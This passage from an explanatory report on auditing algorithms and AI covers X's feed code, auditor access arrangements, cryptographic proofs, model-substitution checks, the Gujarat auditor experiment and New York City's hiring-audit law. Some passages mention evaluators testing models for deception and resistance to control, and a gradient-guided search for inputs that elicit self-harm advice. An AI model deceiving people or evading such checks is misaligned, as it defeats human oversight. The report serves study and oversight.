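| Source of the gold, grey and legacy checkmarks | Opaque | How X assigns them |
| Code for the feed's video carousel | Opaque | How X selects, filters and ranks the videos |
| Values of the 30 ranking weights | Parameter-dependent | Which kinds of engagement X rewards |
| On/off switches | Parameter-dependent | Whether Grok's labels, Phoenix and several other features are active |

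As a result, the repository doesn't contain enough to reproduce anyone's feed, and Musk's promise of "reasonable accuracy" was not met for this version. The audit is more useful as a list of specific things to ask X for. For example, a vetted researcher in the EU could request the 30 weights under Article 40 instead of asking in general terms how the feed works.

### Old code that could mislead an auditor

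When X rebuilt the feed in 2025, it left three older pipelines (sequences of steps that produce part of the feed) in the repository. Their files refer to 36 settings that the 2025 version doesn't define. The current feed doesn't use these files, so the undefined settings aren't among its missing parts. Bekavac and Mayer found all 36 settings in the version from July 2023.

One group of these settings controlled filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links. An auditor who searched the repository for that word could have reported that X was suppressing its competitors, based on code the feed no longer runs. Another setting exempted verified users from a restriction on reaching strangers. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that they would have made such mistakes without the third step of their method.

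### How Grok made moderation harder to inspect

The 2023 release included training code for a model that detects abusive posts. X withheld the trained model and its data, but outsiders could see the model's design and the eight kinds of abuse it was meant to recognise. A researcher with access to the trained model could have tested which posts it classified as abusive.

The 2025 version can attach 13 pieces of information from Grok to each post, including whether it is spam, violent or "low quality" and how much it resembles "slop". The code shows what happens to a post with a given label, such as removal by the spam filter, but not what makes Grok apply the label. Grok's labels are off by default in the code, so outsiders also can't tell how much X relies on them.

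Publishing Grok's model and prompts would help, but an auditor who ran Grok again on the same post might still get a different label. To check past decisions, auditors would need the labels that X stores after Grok produces them.

One label records whether a post leans left, right or neither. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for statistics, and it doesn't affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the published code that contradicts this. But if a logging switch is on, the system records how many posts of each leaning it showed to each user. Bekavac and Mayer couldn't determine whether X's unpublished systems use these records, for example to target adverts. A regulator would have good reason to ask, because the EU gives political data extra protection.

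### What the code revealed about paying users

The clearest finding is that X was selling an advantage in ranking with its paid blue checkmark. In March 2023, the code multiplied the scores of posts by users with the checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Views didn't necessarily rise by the same factors, because a post's place in the feed also depends on the scores of competing posts. An auditor who only watched the feed would have struggled to separate this advantage from the popularity of the users who had paid.

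X had removed both multipliers by the 2025 version, but verification status remained an input to the ranking model. That status could raise or lower a post's score, but outsiders can't see by how much. The EU's fine on X didn't concern the checkmark's effect on ranking.

Readers of the 2023 code also found labels that were harder to interpret, named "author_is_elon", "author_is_democrat" and "author_is_republican". A critic quoted by Fortune (2023) thought the explanation was "probably pretty boring". Gregor Wiedemann, a social scientist quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, said the 2023 code directly revealed a preference for Musk's posts. The names alone don't show who is right, because a system could use such labels either to promote posts or just to count them.

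### What X has published since

In January 2026, X published a new version of the system in a separate repository. Bekavac and Mayer didn't audit this version, which uses a model based on Grok to rank posts. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" and said outsiders couldn't really use it for auditing. X had left out the trained model and, "for security reasons", the ranking weights.

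Musk promised to repeat the release every four weeks, with notes for developers, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The next big updates came on 15 May and 13 August. In May, X (2026) added a version of the ranking process that outsiders can run from start to finish.

The August release was much larger and included ranking weights and code for the filters that limit a post's visibility. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it.

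That comparison is easy to misread because the model multiplies each weight by the predicted probability of the action. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a copied link has a weight of 40. If the model predicts a 10% chance that a viewer will like a post and a 0.1% chance that they will copy its link, the like adds 0.10 to the score and the copied link adds only 0.04.

X also began testing a tool that lets users download a list of the labels X has applied to their account or posts. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, said people could give this list and the source code to an AI model to find out what affects their reach, according to Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026).

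The August release fills some of the gaps that Bekavac and Mayer found in the earlier system, most obviously the ranking weights. But *What's missing* (2026), an unsigned guide to the repository, lists parts that X still withholds, including Grok's prompts, the trained values of the live ranking model and some moderation cut-offs. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that Coleman told TechCrunch outsiders can run the ranker, but if the guide is right, they can't run it with the model that ranks real users' posts.

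### Whether X runs the code it publishes

Outsiders can read the repository but can't see what runs on X's servers. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, saw no sign in 2023 that the published parts weren't authentic, but authentic code can soon be out of date. Musk said in March 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, while the original repository had only two substantial updates between then and September 2025. X can also change settings without changing the code, and use different settings for different groups of users.

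An auditor can look for contradictions between the published code and the live feed. For example, the 48-hour limit suggests that test accounts shouldn't receive older posts. Finding older posts wouldn't prove that X was running different code, though, because they might have come from the video carousel, whose code X hadn't published. If the accounts received only recent posts, that would fit the published rule but also many others.

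In July 2026, Musk promised to publish all of X's code and invite independent reviewers to confirm that it matched the live system. Ten days after his first announcement, X still hadn't named the reviewers or explained how they would work, according to IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026). The August release covered only part of X's code, and Social Media Today doesn't mention an outside review in its report on the release. To confirm the match, reviewers would need access to X's servers or some technical proof from X of which code and model it was running.

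### What X has good reason to withhold

X says it wants people to be able to find out for themselves whether it is limiting their reach and whether the system is fair. Musk has said that only complete transparency can earn trust. In 2023, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) called the first release "transparency theater", partly because X had changed the API that researchers used to collect data, which made other kinds of research harder. CSMaP's *Twitter's Transparency Theater* makes a fair point, since published code is a poor substitute for data on what users see.

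Companies also have good reasons not to publish everything. A spammer who knew the exact cut-off for removal could stay just below it. Damon McCoy, a security researcher, warned in NYU Tandon's *Elon Musk's plan to open source the twitter algorithm won't solve anything* that revealing too much could create security problems, including subtle ways to exploit the machine learning. Publishing everything could also expose trade secrets and any personal information in the training data.

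These reasons don't apply equally to every missing part. X withheld the ranking weights in January for security reasons but published weights in August, so it evidently came to think the risk was acceptable. A general definition of "low quality" would help a spammer much less than Grok's exact prompts would. X could also publish how often each label is wrong and which parts of the code are in use without revealing how to evade a filter. Vetted researchers could examine the more sensitive material privately.

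### Publishing the test but not the product

Most large platforms keep their recommendation code closed. Some companies publish only the tools they use for testing, as pymetrics did with its software for comparing groups' pass rates. Outsiders can inspect the calculation and run it on their own data, but to learn how the company's product treats people, they would also need the product's results and the cut-offs its customers use.

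Test results would be more useful than source code for checking a claim about pass rates. Source code is better evidence of how a product works. X's code, for example, can show whether paying users get a boost. To measure the boost, an auditor still has to test the live feed, ideally by comparing the scores of identical posts from accounts with and without the checkmark.

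## Checking a system without disclosing its secrets

X has published more of its product than most companies have, but outsiders still can't run the model that ranks real posts. Other companies withhold material for much the same reasons: to protect trade secrets and users' privacy, and to keep people from getting around safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material. Companies also worry about theft, because a thief who obtains a model's parameters can run it without the company's filters.

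These are mostly arguments against publishing the material. They also apply, though less strongly, to showing it to a few auditors under contract, because each additional reader could leak it.

Auditors argue that testing a system only from outside produces weak findings and that secrecy can hide faults. New York City's crime laboratory, for example, wrote a program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, to judge whether a suspect's DNA was in a mixture from several people. The lab kept the source code secret until 2016, when a federal judge ordered it to show the code to a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams. As Kirchner reports in ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* (2017), Adams found that the program dropped some data from its calculations in ways its users might not notice, which could change the result. The lab defended the program, and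 other experts couldn't judge the dispute for themselves until ProPublica persuaded the judge to make the code public.

### What queries can't show

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. They based much of their argument on what an auditor can do with the model's parameters.

Auditors can use access to a model's parameters to search for failures. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether adding any string of 20 word fragments to a question would make a chatbot encourage self-harm. If the chatbot's vocabulary has 50,000 fragments, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible strings, and an auditor who can only send queries has to guess which to try. An auditor with the parameters can calculate how small changes to the input would raise or lower the probability of the harmful answer, and use the results to choose which strings to try next.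 A failed search doesn't prove that no such string exists, but this test is much harder to pass than one based on guessing.

The auditor can also retrain the model briefly on a few examples to see whether the company removed a harmful behaviour or only suppressed it. Diakopoulos similarly notes that an auditor with access to the model's parameters can check whether retraining undermines a chatbot's guardrails. This check matters most when customers can retrain the model themselves.

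Finally, the auditor can look for signs of a trait such as sex in the model's internal calculations. A model can represent an applicant's sex without using it, so the auditor also has to alter the internal value and see whether the score changes.

Many ethics audits need none of this, because queries alone can measure pass rates and error rates. Auditors need more than queries to find the causes of failures, or to find rare failures that someone could trigger deliberately. To learn what the company knew, they need documents and interviews rather than the system's parameters.

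Casper and colleagues also responded to the objection that deeper access would lead to leaks, proposing technical, physical and legal safeguards. One example is an interface that lets auditors run analyses on a model without giving them its parameters. Companies and researchers have tried several such arrangements, which differ in how much the public can verify afterwards.

### Confidentiality agreements with a right to publish

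In the simplest arrangement, the auditor signs a nondisclosure agreement covering certain information, and the company agrees to let the auditor publish the findings. The pymetrics auditors worked on these terms. The most important question is who decides whether a passage is confidential, and on what grounds.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing its open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI read the review before publication and asked for one material change. METR had compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to show how the company had followed up on a recommendation to state its risk thresholds clearly. OpenAI considers unpublished drafts confidential, so METR removed the comparison. METR disclosed the edit and said its conclusions hadn't changed.

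This was a mild use of the power, but readers lost some evidence of how OpenAI responded to criticism. They know this only because METR was free to mention it. An agreement should therefore let the auditor say that material was redacted and whether the redaction affected a conclusion.

An auditor who has seen the full text can also judge the company's own redactions. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, except where noted, the report contained no redactions important to its conclusions.

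The public can verify very little directly under such an agreement. Readers can see the auditor's methods and reasoning, and the contract if the parties publish it, but they have to trust the auditor's account of the secret evidence. Companies have to trust the auditor not to leak that evidence. METR (2026) describes sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

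### Supervised reading rooms

A company that won't release its code can let the auditor read it on site. The auditor works at a computer with no internet connection, and the company may check any notes before the auditor takes them away. Brundage and colleagues suggest a version in which only some members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a stricter agreement.

Reading the code suits questions about what a program does with a given input, such as whether it boosts paying users. The auditor can trace the rule through the code, as Bekavac and Mayer did with X's, and ask for any missing parts. This method is less suitable for a trained model. Nobody can learn how a large model treats people by reading its parameters, so the auditor needs to run it.

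Outsiders also cannot see whether the auditor read the files carefully or whether the company supplied all the relevant ones. The auditor can at least record a hash of every file on the day of the review and publish the list. If a court or regulator later obtains the code, it can check whether the auditor saw the same version.

### Running the auditor's code on the company's data

In a secure computing environment, the auditor's code runs where the data is held. The company supplies synthetic records, the auditor writes and tests an analysis on them, and the company's system then runs that analysis on the real records. Only the results leave the environment, after a check that they don't identify anyone. Meta, for instance, lets approved researchers analyse public Facebook and Instagram posts in a "clean room" that restricts what they can download.

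Totals can still expose individuals. If the auditor learns how many of 50 women passed a hiring test, and then how many passed when one particular applicant is excluded, the difference reveals that applicant's result. The environment can prevent this by withholding results for small groups, but this may rule out the combined groups, such as Black women, that an ethics auditor most wants to examine.

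It can also add a random amount of noise to each count. A standard method, differential privacy, draws the noise from a bell-like curve whose spread depends on a privacy setting ε:

$$\text{published count} = \text{true count} + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{standard deviation of the noise} = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8 people. In the earlier example, 19 of 50 women passed a test that half the men passed, an impact ratio of 0.76. Noise of one standard deviation in the women's count would move the published ratio to 0.65 or 0.87, on either side of the four-fifths line. With 380 of 1,000 women passing, the same noise would change the ratio by less than 0.01. Noise can therefore protect the people in a large audit with little loss of accuracy, but it can make the results of a small audit unreliable.

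The auditor can publish the code, the synthetic records and the totals, but readers still can't tell whether the company ran that code on complete and genuine data.

Special hardware can solve part of this problem. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents the machine's operator can't normally read. The processor can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies exactly which program it loaded. *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a prototype that runs an auditor's tests on a company's model inside such an area, with Meta's Llama 3.1 as the model. The prototype hides the model's parameters from the auditor and the test questions from the company, and anyone can check the signed result.

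The weak point is physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. In an audit, the company being checked often owns the machine, so an independent data centre would be a safer place for the test.

### Auditors who work inside the company

Embedded auditors work in the company's offices for weeks or months, with access to some of its internal systems and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both began such programmes in autumn 2026. Their auditors are looking mainly for models that deceive people or resist control, not for discrimination. An ethics auditor would need similar terms to study, for example, how a chatbot treats distressed users.

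Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external evaluators need to work inside AI companies. Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release, when the company may already have been using it internally for a long time. Many risks also depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

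Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR "employee-like" access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools. Anthropic can require certain sensitive findings to be redacted, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it can't veto publication. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

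A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organisation's access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

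Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited written reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single large training run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

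OpenAI can ask for the redaction of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, don't allow a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, so its public report will omit part of what it tested, but the OpenAI board committee responsible for safety will get the complete version.

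OpenAI can also ask to delay publication. A delay can be justified while the company fixes a weakness, but if it is long, the report may describe a system the company has already replaced.

Anthropic's terms are better on access, since its auditors don't have to ask for each additional thing they need. OpenAI's agreements have one feature worth copying. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential to the deal. Apollo has already used that right to say that OpenAI narrowed the four-month project, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in early December. Apollo may now be unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether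 safeguards would catch them.

An auditor with deep access has already publicly disagreed with the company it reviewed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of that report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months after that date.

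Outsiders can read METR's argument but can't check it against the same evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on such private judgements. In her view, there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. She argues that the field can't develop standards without open evidence.

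Her objection is weaker when a claim is precise. An embedded auditor who checks whether a hiring tool's impact ratio is at least 0.8 does a calculation that other experts would do in much the same way. Readers of a verdict such as "low risk" depend on the auditor's judgement, so the auditor should publish as much of the evidence as the company will allow.

### Proving a result without revealing the model

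Cryptography offers a way to publish a result that anyone can verify, even though the model stays secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. In an audit, the statement might be: "The model we committed to on 1 March gave these scores to these 800 résumés." The process has six steps:

1. The company discloses the model's architecture, meaning the sequence of calculations it performs, but keeps the parameters secret.
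2. It publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the parameters and a secret random number. This works like the hash of an auditor's held-back questions. The company can't later switch to different parameters without the mismatch showing.
3. The auditor chooses the test inputs. This has to happen after step 2, or the company could build a model to suit them.
4. The company runs the model on the inputs and returns the scores.
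5. It also produces a proof that it knows parameters which match the commitment and which give exactly these scores.
6. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment, the inputs and the scores, usually within seconds.

The fifth step works because software can turn a long calculation into a claim that two polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can have the same value at no more than *d* points. If the company has to show that they agree at a point chosen at random from *p* possibilities, then:

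$$P(\text{a false claim passes}) \le \frac{d}{p}$$

If *d* is about 30 million and *p* is around 10<sup>76</sup>, a typical size in these systems, the chance is less than 1 in 10<sup>68</sup>. The company also mixes random values into the polynomials, so the values it reveals at the test point disclose nothing about the parameters.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended this to training. In its system, ZkAudit, the company commits to its training data as well as its parameters, then proves that training on those data produced those parameters. An auditor can then request any calculation on the data or the model, and the company returns the answer with a proof. A photographer could check whether a company had trained on a particular picture without seeing the rest of the collection, and an ethics auditor could get pass rates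 by group without learning anything else.

Researchers have demonstrated this method on simple recommendation systems and image classifiers, with little or no loss of accuracy. These models are far smaller than a modern chatbot. Size is the main obstacle because producing a proof takes much longer than running the model.

In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved the output of language models with 13 billion parameters. Each proof took under 15 minutes and was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes per answer, an audit with 1,000 questions would occupy one machine for about ten days. If a suitable machine rented for $2 an hour, this would cost about $500, which is cheap for an audit. But if the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model 100 times as large would need 25 hours per answer, and the same audit would take one machine almost three years.

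Proofs are getting faster. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reduced the proving time for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, to under 25 seconds. Many hiring tools and risk scores are smaller still, so for them the time a proof takes is no longer a good reason to avoid one. Someone would still have to write the product's whole calculation, including its data preparation, in a form that the proof system can handle.

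A proof also can't correct bad inputs. If a company invents the applicants or records their race wrongly, it can still give a valid proof of a meaningless impact ratio.

### Is the audited model the one that customers get?

Even a valid proof covers only the model that the company committed to. The company could commit to a fair model, prove that it is fair and give its customers a different one. The other arrangements have the same problem. The code in a reading room may not be the code on the servers, and pymetrics' auditors had to assume that the material they received matched the live system.

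Companies have shown officials a different product from the one their customers use. In *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide* (2017), Isaac of The New York Times revealed that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to identify officials trying to catch its drivers operating illegally. The app showed them cars that didn't exist, or none at all. Uber defended the tool as protection against people who violated its terms of service, then said it would stop using it against local regulators.

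A company may also disclose only part of the difference. In April 2025, Meta entered an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking based on votes for the better of two chatbot answers, but released a different version for download. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to voters.

In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove that if a model can fit any data at all, no strategy for choosing audit questions estimates a property such as equal pass rates better than picking them at random. A large model is flexible enough to give fair answers to any set of test questions and unfair ones elsewhere. If a company uses a simple formula instead, a few well-chosen questions reveal how it must treat everyone else. Random questions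 protect the auditor only if the company can't tell them from ordinary use.

An auditor can detect manipulation better with knowledge that the company lacks. To make a biased model look fair, a company usually has to change some correct answers to wrong ones. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that an auditor who already knows the right answers can detect this once there are too many errors, which limits how much unfairness the company can hide. The method fails if the auditor's answers come from a public dataset, because the company can tune its model to match them.

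The most direct defence is to compare the audited system with what real customers receive. Suppose a résumé screener always gives the same decision on the same application, and that the live version decides a share *d* of applications differently from the audited one. The auditor obtains *n* random decisions from employers or applicants and runs the same applications through the audited version. The chance of noticing no difference is:

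$$P(\text{all } n \text{ decisions agree}) = (1-d)^n$$

If the versions differ on 5% of applications, an auditor who checks 10 decisions would miss the substitution 60% of the time, while one who checks 60 would miss it less than 5% of the time. If the versions differ on only 1%, the auditor needs to check about 300 decisions to keep the miss rate below 5%.

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor has to compare the rates of harmful answers from the audited system and from ordinary accounts. To have an 80% chance of telling a 10% rate from a 5% rate at the usual significance level, the auditor would need about 430 answers from each. A mismatch doesn't prove deception. The company may have updated the product, or the customer may use different settings, so the auditor should ask for an explanation before making an accusation.

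A company can make this comparison much easier by keeping reliable records. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) combines such records with zero-knowledge proofs. The company commits to its answers as it serves customers, and the auditor later demands proofs for a random sample of them. The number of answers the auditor has to check barely grows with the number of customers, for the same reason as in the formula above. The system works for models with tens of millions of parameters. Its protection depends on customers insisting that their answers are in the record, since the company could otherwise answer some customers without logging it.

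Attestation can also work on the live product. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, the cloud service behind its AI features, so that an iPhone sends data only to servers that can prove they run software Apple has listed publicly. An AI company could similarly prove to customers that its product runs the audited model. Customers would still have to trust the hardware and whoever physically controls it.

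Without such tools, auditors can buy the product as ordinary customers and run some tests unannounced. Embedded auditors can look at the systems that send each customer's request to a model, and at the people who operate them. These methods do not give certainty. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, of which only the highest can rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now.

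### How much access each question needs

Diakopoulos recommends matching the access to the scope of the audit. He also points out that auditors may need it from more than one organisation, because the employer that uses a tool may rely on another company's model. For most questions, the least access that will do is well short of everything the company has:

| Audit question | Least access needed | What the auditor can publish |
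|---|---|---|
| Does a name change an applicant's score? | Queries with matched pairs | All inputs, scores and code |
| How often does a chatbot give wrong answers on a topic? | Queries through ordinary accounts | Questions, answers and grades, apart from any questions held back |
| Does a hiring tool pass groups of real applicants at different rates? | The auditor's code run on the company's records | The code, and totals for groups large enough to protect individuals |
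| Does the product give paying users an advantage by rule? | Source code and settings, in a reading room | The rule in general terms, and hashes of the files |
| Can someone defeat the safeguards deliberately? | Model parameters, or an interface that allows the same attacks | Failure rates and types of attack, but not working examples |
| Did the company train its model on particular people's data? | Training data, or a zero-knowledge proof about them | The answer, with the proof if there is one |
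| Did the company know about a fault and leave it in place? | Internal records and staff interviews | Findings, with a note of any redaction that affected them |
| Do customers get the system that the auditor tested? | Real customers' results, and the audited version to compare them with | The sample size, the number of mismatches and the company's explanation |

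## Who commissions and pays for audits

Even an auditor with all the access it needs may soften a report if the company under audit decides who gets the next contract. How strong that temptation is depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish the findings. The main arrangements are:

| Who commissions the audit | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who may publish |
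|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer, such as pymetrics | The developer | The developer | Both sides, by contract | Whoever the contract allows |
| An employer under New York City's Local Law 144 | The employer | The employer, unless the tool's vendor supplies an audit | The law sets a minimum | The employer must post a summary |
| A platform under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform | The law | The platform must publish the report, without confidential parts |
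| A regulator | The regulator | Taxpayers, or companies through a levy | The regulator | The regulator |
| Journalists, academics or charities | They do the work or hire someone | Donors, universities or news organisations | They do | They do, at their own legal risk |

pymetrics paid its auditors in advance, but after a bad result it could still have taken its next audit elsewhere. Journalists, academics and charities don't depend on the company for work, but they usually have the least access, and they have interests of their own. An alarming finding may bring a charity more attention and donations than a reassuring one. They also tend to pick famous products, so an obscure screening tool may never get an audit unless a law requires it.

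### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from environmental regulation. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the pollution control board of Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures the pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and reports to the plant and the state pollution control board. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The system had strong safeguards on paper: audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

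Everyone involved told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one, the old system continued. In the other, they changed four things:

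- Choice: the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Payment: a central fund, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Spot checks: staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings, typically about ten days later.
- Bonuses: in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

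Auditors knew about the 20% rate but not which plants the colleges would visit. If an auditor invented the readings at ten plants and each had an independent 20% chance of a check, the chance of escaping every check would be 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%.

To calculate the bonuses, the researchers subtracted the college's reading for each pollutant from the auditor's and divided the result by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings, so that different pollutants were comparable. They then averaged these differences separately for water and air:

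$$\text{accuracy score} = \frac{\text{average difference for water} + \text{average difference for air}}{2}$$

An auditor whose readings all matched the college's would score zero.

### False reports and real pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, and 73% of their readings were in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit.

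Under the old system, the colleges found that about 56% of readings across all pollutants met the limit, but auditors had reported that about 85% did. The new system reduced this false reporting rate of 29 percentage points by 23 points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year). These firms reported higher pollution at plants the researchers assigned to them than at plants that hired them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on recruiting more honest auditors.

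About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. These plants had good reason to worry about honest reports, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off electricity or water at about one plant in ten.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they couldn't measure how much each one contributed. They do have some non-experimental evidence that the bonuses helped. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without spot checks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with spot checks. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements has a reason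 to invent them.

### How far the result applies to AI

AI auditors face similar incentives. A company that chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one, and many audits report a figure with a well-known pass mark, such as an impact ratio of 0.8. No comparable experiment on AI auditors appears to exist, and several differences make the size of the effect hard to predict.

Two honest auditors of a chatbot may ask different questions and grade the answers differently, so a bonus for agreeing with a second auditor could reward conventional methods instead of accuracy. This is less of a problem for pollution audits, where standard instruments should give honest auditors similar readings, and for hiring tools, where both auditors can work from the same records.

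Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. The Gujarat study involved 42 audit firms in its first year. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on a few organisations for their embedded assessments, so choosing one at random would make less difference.

The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI audits, because it depended on a regulator that punished bad results. An honest audit of an AI product may have no consequences. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. But the experiment is strong evidence that rules about independence can fail when the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

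### What New York City requires of employers

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers tools that screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. It requires a yearly audit that includes impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Employers must hire the auditor, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor can't have a financial stake in the employer or in the result, but can accept a fee from the employer. The auditor also makes many of the technical decisions. Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules don't settle how the auditor should get access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. The auditor can leave out data from certain periods if the report says so.

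Local Law 144 doesn't require a tool to pass its audit. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and legally keep using the tool under that law, although doing so might violate federal discrimination law.

Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same software does not.

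### How few audits employers posted

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because outsiders can't tell which of them used a covered tool. If half of the 391 did, the 18 would be about 9% of those that needed an audit. If only 20 did, the 18 would be 90%. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an audit is missing but outsiders can't tell whether the law required one.

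Some employers may have paid for an audit and then decided not to post it because withholding it could be cheaper. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 over a year, but a poor impact ratio on a public website might help to prompt a federal discrimination case, which could cost much more.

Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This looks a little like the Gujarat auditors' implausibly good results, but there are more innocent explanations. Employers with worse results may not have posted them, and combining data from many jobs can hide the jobs with low ratios, as it did at pymetrics. Readers can't tell from the published reports alone which explanation is right, and in Gujarat it took a second set of measurements to find out.

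Gerchick et al. (2025) tried to collect every public audit rather than sample employers. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, still a small number for a city with so many employers. The city has no central register of audits, so they may have missed some.

### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

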